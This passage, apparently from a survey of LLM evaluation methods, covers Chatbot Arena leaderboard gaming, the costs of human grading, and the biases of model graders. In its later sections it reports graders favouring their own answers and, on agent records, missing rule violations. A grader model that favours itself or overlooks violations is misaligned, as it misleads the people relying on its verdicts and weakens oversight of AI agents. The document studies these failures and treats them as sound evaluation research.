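Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects preferences on a much larger scale. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for training reward models, but on a different scale. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win 64% of the votes between them. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard with the same kind of score, reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Chatbot Arena has adjusted its default ranking for such differences in style since May 2025.

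*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage this gives, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

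LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from noise.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that new votes gradually remove it. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes, so it matters only between models that are nearly level. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and several of the study's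 authors work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first, shorter reply left out the question of publishing only the best score. In the longer reply, LMArena says any developer may test several versions. If a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena also promises to label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

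Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking and found that removing two, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model. This is a worst case, and losing two random votes would rarely matter. Rankings from MT-Bench, which used expert judges and carefully written prompts, were much harder to change. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also found MT-Bench more stable and attributes this partly to its expert judgements, though wider gaps between its models could also contribute.

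Voters can also become harder to satisfy over time while their preferences between models hardly change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had stayed the same. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

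If testers graded answers to the original prompts in January and answers to the perturbed prompts in June, a drift of that size would add about 8.6 points to the share of bad answers, even if the perturbation had no effect. Grading both sets in the same period and in mixed order avoids the problem.

Pairwise votes have a different weakness when the answers are very similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. They argue that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. A model's answers to an original and a perturbed prompt may also be near-copies, so a clear preference for one could rest on a small detail.

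Arena scores themselves provide little evidence of robustness. Visitors' prompts no doubt include typing errors, but the site doesn't compare a model's answers to two wordings of the same request.

### People in robustness tests

Robustness studies often use human judges, but mostly to check the altered questions rather than the answers. For *Brittlebench*, three experts judged whether a rewording kept the original meaning. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether typing errors looked natural, and *SAGE* (2026) describes a manual check of 350 altered questions. Hua and colleagues did have students mark answers produced under different prompt templates, but those questions had known answers.

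One of the largest tests on open writing tasks relied on a model grader for nearly all its scores. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models 5,000 English prompts that imitated different levels of fluency. Each one-point rise in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Two people rated 100 of the roughly 170,000 answers. They agreed fairly well (alpha 0.71), and the model grader's scores correlated at 0.55 with their average rating. This check is too small to show whether people would also see such a slight difference between answers to fluent and less fluent prompts.

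Medical researchers have run smaller tests with closer attention to individual answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*, had five doctors grade answers from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. In a separate robustness test, the researchers wrote ten variants of the opening question from each of 27 medical dialogues, including misspelled and ungrammatical ones. They sorted the new answers into three groups: the same meaning as before, a different meaning but medically sound, and a different meaning with a medical error. The middle group is useful for open questions because it separates harmless changes from medical errors. But a repeated mistake counts as consistent, as it does in other consistency measures. Some variants also changed the meaning of the question, so an unchanged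 answer to them could be wrong.

*AI-Driven Patient Education in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that ChatGPT 3.5 answered 13 of 15 questions accurately and gave similar answers when the questions were paraphrased, incomplete or misspelled. Fifteen questions are too few to establish robustness. Even if a perturbation worsened 18% of answers in general, a test of 15 questions would have a 5% chance of finding no worse answers.

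Graders should not know which answers came from perturbed prompts, because someone who expects a worse answer may find more faults in it. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. When they paired some answers with the wrong question, crowdworkers rated those answers as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts independently of the question. A poor first impression had apparently lowered the factuality rating.

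A garbled prompt could create the same kind of impression, so human graders, like reward models, should be given the original prompt alongside both answers. Zhou and colleagues did this for their model grader by giving it a clean translation of every prompt. Grading against the original prompt is fair only if the perturbation preserved its meaning.

An answer can still reveal its source. *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a comparison of doctors' and chatbots' replies to patients, removed four replies in which a model had said that it was an AI. In a robustness test, a reply might begin "I assume you meant Kyoto", which reveals that the prompt was perturbed. Removing such replies could bias the result, because only perturbed prompts would produce them. Hiding only the revealing phrase from the grader would be safer.

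### Sample size and expert hours

Suppose that experts mark answers to open questions as good or bad, and that a perturbation turns 10% of the answers from good to bad and 5% from bad to good. The share of good answers then falls by 5 percentage points. These changes include the ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

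n = (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² / d²,

where s is the share of questions whose mark changes in either direction and d is the net fall. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.05, n is about 470.

The calculation is easier to follow with whole questions:

1. Out of 470 questions, about 47 turn bad and 23 or 24 turn good, a net loss of about 23.5.
2. If the perturbation had no effect, the 70 or so changes would be equally likely to go either way. The net loss would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 8.4.
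3. The test therefore treats a net loss above about 16.5 as significant.
4. With a true average loss of 23.5, the observed loss exceeds 16.5 about 80% of the time.

A larger effect needs fewer questions. If 15% of the answers turned bad and 5% turned good, about 155 would be enough.

At Xu and colleagues' pace of 15 to 30 minutes per pair of answers, one expert would need about 118 to 235 hours to mark 470 pairs. At the average of $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3,600 to $7,300. Reports of the kind Hwang and colleagues studied would take longer. Marking them by criterion and ranking them took about 30 minutes per report, so 470 pairs, or 940 reports, would take 470 hours. These figures cover one model and one kind of perturbation. Testing five models on the shorter answers would take about 590 to 1,175 hours.

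Reference answers can lower the cost. For *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators compared long answers by checking which contained more of the key information in a reference text. They earned $2 per question for four to six comparisons, or $0.33 to $0.50 per comparison, while Xu and colleagues paid $3.25. But this method gives no credit for correct information that is missing from the reference, so it suits explanations better than travel plans.

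Marking errors sharply increase the expert time needed. Suppose each mark has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, so that two experts would agree on 82% of answers. The measured fall shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the share of questions with different marks rises from 15% to 27.6%. The formula then gives about 1,350 questions, nearly three times as many, which would take experts 340 to 675 hours to mark. If the same expert marks both answers to a question, the increase may be smaller, because a strict expert is likely to be strict with both.

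Having three experts mark each answer and taking the majority would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and the number of questions needed to about 660. But the experts would have to read 1,980 pairs in total instead of 1,350. If suitable questions are easy to find, adding questions therefore requires less expert reading than adding experts for each answer. The tester still needs two experts to mark part of the sample to measure their agreement.

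Studies that compare dozens of models far exceed this budget. At the same pace, having an expert read each answer in Zhou and colleagues' test once would take between 21,000 and 43,000 hours.

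## How closely model graders match people

A model grader compares two long answers in seconds, while an expert may need half an hour. Whether the grader's judgment can replace the expert's depends on the task, the people it has to match, and what the tester puts in its prompt.

### Four grading designs

The table gives a shortened, invented prompt for each of the four common designs.

| Design | What the grader receives | Shortened prompt |
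|---|---|---|
| Against a reference answer | Question, stored answer, one new answer | "Question: When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? Reference: 1995. Answer: He came back in March 1995. Does the answer agree with the reference? Reply yes or no." |
| Pairwise comparison | Request, two answers | "Request: Plan a week in Japan. Plan A: … Plan B: … Which plan is better? Reply A, B or tie." |
| Rubric | Request, one answer, written criteria | "Give one point for each criterion the plan meets: it covers seven days; every museum is open on the day of the visit; the train times are realistic." |
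| No reference | Question, one answer | "Question: When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? Answer: He came back in March 1995. Is the answer correct? Reply yes or no." |

Testers often combine these designs, for example by giving a pairwise grader a reference answer as well.

### Agreement on preferences and on correctness

MT-Bench did much to popularize model graders in 2023. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts that strong graders agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. That figure has hardly changed since. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labeled for objective correctness. Five of the results follow, with kappa in brackets.

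| Grader | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench (%) | Agreement on JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 (0.45) | 66.7 (0.31) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1 (0.47) | 66.4 (0.28) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9 (0.45) | 83.8 (0.60) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 (0.49) | 95.6 (0.88) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 (0.46) | 81.2 (0.61) |

Newer models are much better than older ones at recognising a correct answer, but only slightly better at predicting which answer a person preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-4o by 29 points on JudgeBench, which tests the first skill, but by less than 2 on MT-Bench, which tests the second. The gain on MT-Bench is probably small because people's preferences differ, which limits how well any grader can match them. Good results on one kind of judgement also don't carry over to the other. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest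 kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, covered a wider range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. They gave 11 models the annotators' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o agreed with people most closely overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on category labels and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on graded marks. Its results varied widely between datasets.

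| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction, ordinary pairs | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with pairs chosen to mislead | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Replies in a conversation (Topical Chat labels) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
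| Safety of a conversation (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well one annotator's judgements agree with the combined judgements of all annotators. GPT-4o exceeded this figure on recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call it an upper bound. This can happen because combining several annotators' judgements evens out individual quirks, so a good grader may be closer to the combined judgement than a typical annotator is.

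Agreement was lowest on safety and toxicity. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which led some models to refuse or to explain instead of giving a judgement. They replaced such replies with random judgements, which would pull kappa towards zero but not below it. The negative values therefore suggest that the models applied different standards from the annotators.

On graded marks, all the models agreed better with nonexperts than with experts. One explanation the researchers offer is that nonexperts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. But experts and nonexperts mostly marked different datasets, so the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on model-written text, and a robustness test produces only model-written text. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning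 did not consistently improve agreement. The models were from 2024, and the JudgeBench results suggest that newer ones would do better where the labels record correctness.

### When the grader has no reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a grader has no reference answer and can't work out the answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a lease on telephones affects a company's accounts, and gave each a long reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

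Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake. Five of the six models then served as graders, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each grader had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows the graders' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, when they marked one answer at a time.

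| Grader | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts without a reference were only slightly better than chance. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the experts more closely with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. The figures probably overstate how well all the graders agree with the experts, because Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

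A reference answer can help model graders even if an expert didn't write it, as long as it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 when they used the experts' references and 0.61 when they used GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a reference that contained a deliberate mistake. Checking a model's answers is therefore a cheaper way to get usable references, but using unchecked answers can be worse than using no reference.

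Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that model graders tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Working in three languages, they first tested how much the graders knew about the task, then had them mark answers with and without a reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this was the largest effect they found and not a typical one. A sample of human judgements generally supported the changes.

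Some graders are too strict instead. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used numerical questions about research on perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus had a kappa of only 0.557 with the true verdicts. It rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify the statistics in them.

Either kind of error makes a score drop look smaller, even if the grader treats original and perturbed answers alike. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

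measured score = (1 − r) × a + f × (1 − a),

and therefore

measured drop = (1 − r − f) × true drop.

Suppose a perturbation lowers the share of right answers from 80% to 60%, and the grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The measured scores are then 90% and 80%, a drop of 10 points instead of 20.

### Where a reference is not enough

A grader with a reference can still be too strict about wording. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% under the grader, compared with 72.0% under human grading. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the reference but less specific.

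A reference answer can make a model grader more accurate, but on open questions it can also mislead the grader. For example, if a user asks for a plan for a week in Japan and the reference plan stays in Kyoto, the grader may mark down a good plan for Hokkaido. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised the grader's balanced accuracy on 500 items from 0.645 to 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers that a grader accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects. On 310 summaries, however, a reference led the grader to flag more correct sentences as errors. The evidence for this harm is weaker, because the increase was within the range of chance under one of two scoring methods.

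*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on 5,000 prompts and found that their overall ratings, given without a reference answer, varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. If most answers get 9 out of 10, a moderate loss of quality may not change the rating.

### Marking by rubric

A rubric lists what the grader should look for without prescribing one answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared model graders with experts on four tasks. It measured the average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' mark as a share of the marking scale. The simplest method gave the grader the rubric in a single prompt. In a more elaborate method, a model first rewrote the rubric in greater detail.

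| Task | GPT-4.1, original rubric | GPT-4.1, rewritten rubric | Nonexperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.159 |
| 48 answers on biology techniques | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | – |
| 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | – |

An error of 0.134 is about 0.7 of a point on the essays' scale of 1 to 6. The rewritten rubric made little difference on two tasks and made grading much less accurate on the others. Two other elaborate methods, which split the rubric into weighted subcriteria or tuned the prompt automatically, also didn't beat the simple method with GPT-4.1. Checking one criterion at a time cut the error of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155 on the biology answers, but slightly raised GPT-4.1's error.

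The report's headline gain of 9 to 25 percentage points is over older or smaller model graders, not people. The comparison with people involved only three nonexperts per task. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimate GPT-4.1's advantage at 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on the biology answers, and the second figure could be due to chance. They also estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts, who needed about five hours for 47 essays.

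To show that a grader can replace an expert, and not only match nonexperts, a tester has to compare the grader's disagreement with experts to the experts' disagreement with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 German medical questions, each with answers from five models. Physicians and nine model graders labelled every answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. A correct answer had to be medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements.

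All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. Each physician had an average kappa of 0.71 with the majority verdict of the other nine, which is higher because individual mistakes affect a majority less. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.69 with the majority of all ten, almost as high as a typical physician, though its 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.75 allows for a somewhat larger gap. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.62, and Gemma 3 4B, the weakest of the nine model graders, reached only 0.33.

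The questions are flashcards with one gap to fill, so most are short-answer questions, and the result is weak evidence of how well the graders would judge long advice to a patient. The model graders also rarely abstained when grading. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Testers therefore can't rely on the grader to flag the answers that need an expert.

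### Judging research proposals

Some judgements are hard to reduce to a rubric. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, especially as it is the highest of several. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The sample is too small to show whether newer models are worse at this task, but there is no sign that they are better.

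### Position preference and order swapping

Pairwise graders may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues gave graders each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If a grader favoured the first answer by 19.2 points and a tester always put the answer to the original prompt first, that answer would win about 69% of the time even if the perturbation had done no harm.

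Testers usually correct for the effect of answer order by running every comparison twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, treated conflicting verdicts as a tie.

A grader's verdicts can depend heavily on answer order even when its average preference for one position is small. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a grader in four languages. The model's average position preference was below 10 points in all of them, but in Swahili it chose the same answer after a swap in only 48% of pairs, about the rate expected from random choice. Grading each pair in both orders and counting disagreements as ties would turn the other 52% into ties, but many of the remaining verdicts could still be due to chance.

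### Length preference and length control

Norman and colleagues also found that the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the grader's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, whereas studies from 2023 had reported a strong preference for long answers. Norman's team used only one grading prompt, so another prompt might give a different result. *BabelJudge* tested the preference more directly by adding redundant text to answers. Its measure of how easily this padding misled the grader was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

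Length control corrects for this preference statistically. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers to instructions. In simplified form, the tester fits

log-odds that answer A wins = q + b × (length of A − length of B),

where b is the effect of length and q is the advantage that remains when the lengths are equal. Suppose that answers to the original prompts are 100 words longer than answers to the perturbed ones and win 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If 100 words add 0.30, q is 0.11, and the adjusted win rate is 53%.

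In a robustness test, this correction can remove part of a real effect. If typing errors make a model leave out one of two causes of baldness, the answer is shorter because it is less complete. The correction would then count some of the loss as an effect of length alone. Reporting the win rate both with and without the correction keeps such a loss visible.

### Self-preference

Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's marks for its own answers with the marks that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five graders marked their own answers higher, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points lower. In five of six cases, graders also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

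These figures may include general leniency. A grader whose acceptance rate was 10 points higher for all answers would appear to have a self-preference of 10 points. To isolate self-preference, a tester would subtract the grader's extra leniency towards answers from other model families.

Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, graders wrongly accepted their own answers more often than those of other models. The difference was largest when graders had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to make the same mistake when it grades the answer, so the difference need not be favouritism. Giving graders an expert's reference answer reduced the difference, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding of little self-preference on extractive questions with references.

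Self-preference mainly distorts comparisons between models. In a test of one model, it raises the scores of both the original and the perturbed answers. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different family than any model in the test.

### What a match with people can prove

When experts make mistakes, a perfect grader will disagree with them. Suppose an expert marks 90% of answers correctly as right or wrong, and a grader gives the same mark as the expert on 85%. The grader's accuracy could be anywhere between 75% and 95%:

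- If the grader repeats all of the expert's mistakes, 10 of the 85 matching marks in every 100 are wrong, and so are the 15 that differ. The grader is right on 75%.
- If the grader avoids all of the expert's mistakes, the 85 matching marks are right, and so are 10 of the 15 that differ. The grader is right on 95%.
- If their mistakes are independent, the grader is right on about 94% and so more accurate than the expert.

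Using the majority verdict of several experts narrows this range, unless the experts share a bias. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases. If crowdworkers overlook errors in confident answers, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, a model grader with the same weakness would agree with them closely.

Combining several graders doesn't necessarily help, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a specialised grader had made on health questions. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the middle verdict of the three never beat the best single grader. In MedQADE, the best panel of five graders had almost the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

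A model grader can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position preferences in Norman and colleagues' study, yet both had test-retest reliability above 0.95. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows the same pattern with essay marks. When its main grader marked the same solution repeatedly, the marks had a standard deviation of 3.45 points, while human reviewers' marks for one solution typically spanned 24 points. But the more lenient model graders gave marks 6 to 18 points above the human average. The systems ranked in the same order whichever grader marked them, so the leniency affected the number of passes more than the ranking.

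### Scoring without a grader

A tester can avoid graders by comparing an answer with a set of reference answers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a simple score is the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in at least one reference. With n = 2, the answer "returned in March 1995" contains "returned in", "in March" and "March 1995". If the only reference is "he returned in 1995", only "returned in" matches, so the score is one out of three. Adding "back in March 1995" to the references raises the score to three out of three.

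Word-overlap scoring always gives the same answer the same score, and no model's preferences affect it. But the wrong answer "returned in March 1994" would still score two out of three. Krumdick and colleagues compared several established word-overlap scores with model graders. Every grader given an expert's reference answer agreed with the experts better than any of these scores did, but some graders without a reference did no better than word overlap.

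## When the grader's own errors change with the input

The earlier calculation of how a grader's mistakes shrink a score drop applies only if the grader has the same error rates on answers to original and perturbed inputs. If the perturbation changes those rates, the measured drop combines a change in the model's performance with a change in the grader's errors, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

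### How changing errors distort a score drop

With p for the share of answers that are good, and s and f for the shares of good and bad answers that the grader passes, the earlier formula becomes

measured pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a perturbation lowers p from 80% to 70%. On the original answers, s is 0.95 and f is 0.15, so the measured pass rate is 79%. The table shows what happens if the grader's errors stay the same or change.

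| Grader on the perturbed answers | s | f | Measured pass rate (%) | Measured drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors as before | 0.95 | 0.15 | 71.0 | 8.0 |
| More lenient with bad answers | 0.95 | 0.30 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Stricter with good answers | 0.85 | 0.15 | 64.0 | 15.0 |

The true drop is 10 points in every row. If p had stayed at 80%, the stricter grader would have passed 71% of the perturbed answers, the same as in the first row. A tester who saw the score fall from 79% to 71% could not tell whether the model got worse or the grader got stricter.

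Which error matters more depends on the mix of good and bad answers. When 70% of the perturbed answers are good, each one-point fall in s adds 0.7 points to the measured drop, while each one-point rise in f removes only 0.3. When most answers are good, a small increase in strictness can therefore distort the measured drop more than a larger increase in leniency.

A perturbation could change the grader's errors if the grader is given the altered question, as TREvaL's reward model was, or if the answers change in style or length. It could also do so if the new answers differ so little from the originals that the grader can hardly choose between them. None of the studies below measured s and f before and after a harmless rewording of the question, but they test parts of this process.

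### Rewording the grader's instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested how rewording a grader's instruction affects its verdicts. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". They gave 25 graders 880 items from four collections that people had already labelled. Each grader judged an item under two wordings and then judged it again under the same wordings, which gives

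agreement lost = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between two wordings.

Like the repeated sampling described earlier, the subtraction is meant to remove random variation. The averages below leave out graders whose repeated grades matched on less than 90% of a task's items.

| What the grader decides | Items | Agreement lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 |
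| Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 5.7 |
| Which of two responses is better | 130 | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 250 | 3.4 |

Ratings were the least stable, partly because five options leave more room for disagreement than two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. Most ratings that disagreed on the full scale differed by one point.

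Graders also differed widely. On coherence, Llama 3 8B lost 33.2 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. Several graders came from the same developers and might share weaknesses, so the researchers also ran an analysis that accounted for this. In that analysis, only the losses on coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice.

The subtraction makes noisy graders look stable. Suppose a grader passes an answer 90% of the time under one wording and 70% of the time under another. Two verdicts under the first wording agree 82% of the time and two under the second agree 58% of the time, for an average of 70%. Verdicts from different wordings agree 66% of the time, so the measured loss is only 4 points even though the pass rate has shifted by 20 points. The same thing happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside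 agent software instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, but its agreement with itself fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%, so the measured loss shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4.

An earlier version of the benchmark had serious faults, and the researchers withdrew it after review. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the description said they came from established benchmarks. The correct candidate always came first in paired comparisons, so a grader that always answered "A" looked perfect. One instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated the disagreement. The new version fixes these faults, but it includes no OpenAI models, and no independent person or model has checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement.

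Hua and colleagues found that a model grader removes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, but this left open how sensitive the grader is to its own prompt. JudgeSense also examines that question. Its result doesn't translate directly into a change in s or f. If rewording the grader's prompt makes it pass five more good answers and fail five other good ones, s stays the same. A tester would also normally keep the grader's prompt fixed throughout a robustness test. The result does show that a grader's error rates apply only to a particular model and prompt, so a tester who rewords the prompt has to measure them again.

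### Repeating the same comparison

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured random variation more closely by having two small OpenAI graders compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. The pairs came from 29 tasks, and both answers in a pair were usually good. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The variation was concentrated in certain tasks. Each grader had eight tasks on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed. The order of the answers varied between runs, so some of this variation may reflect a preference for answers in a certain position.

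Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Rewording the grading prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from 20 runs and Yagubyan didn't check how often repeating those runs with the same prompt would change the majority.

A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority verdict of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Repeating a comparison therefore makes the result more reproducible. But both figures measure agreement with the grader's own usual verdict, so if a perturbation makes the grader consistently stricter, repeating the comparison 11 times won't correct for it.

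### Changing the answer instead of the instruction

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, another RAND study, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered the text given to the grader. They changed its layout, paraphrased it, made it longer or shorter, or rewrote it to reverse the correct verdict. The table shows how often, on average, four graders gave the expected verdict. PERSUADE consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS are safety tests with mainly yes-or-no verdicts.

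| Change to the answer | PERSUADE (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Spacing or indentation (average of three tests) | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Reversed verdict | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. The first row only partly supports this. On the essays, the graders did slightly better after layout changes than with no changes, so their low scores there reflect ordinary grading errors. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did much more harm than layout changes. Each test used only 10 to 16 items, too few to tell whether the conclusion holds.

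Their fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, shows that graders can err in opposite directions. The graders read 32 records of AI agents at work, 16 edited to break the marking criteria and 16 edited to meet them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations and wrongly failed one good record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly failed four good records. Both were right on 26 records, so a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. If a perturbation mainly produced subtle faults, Opus would be more likely than Gemini to understate the damage.

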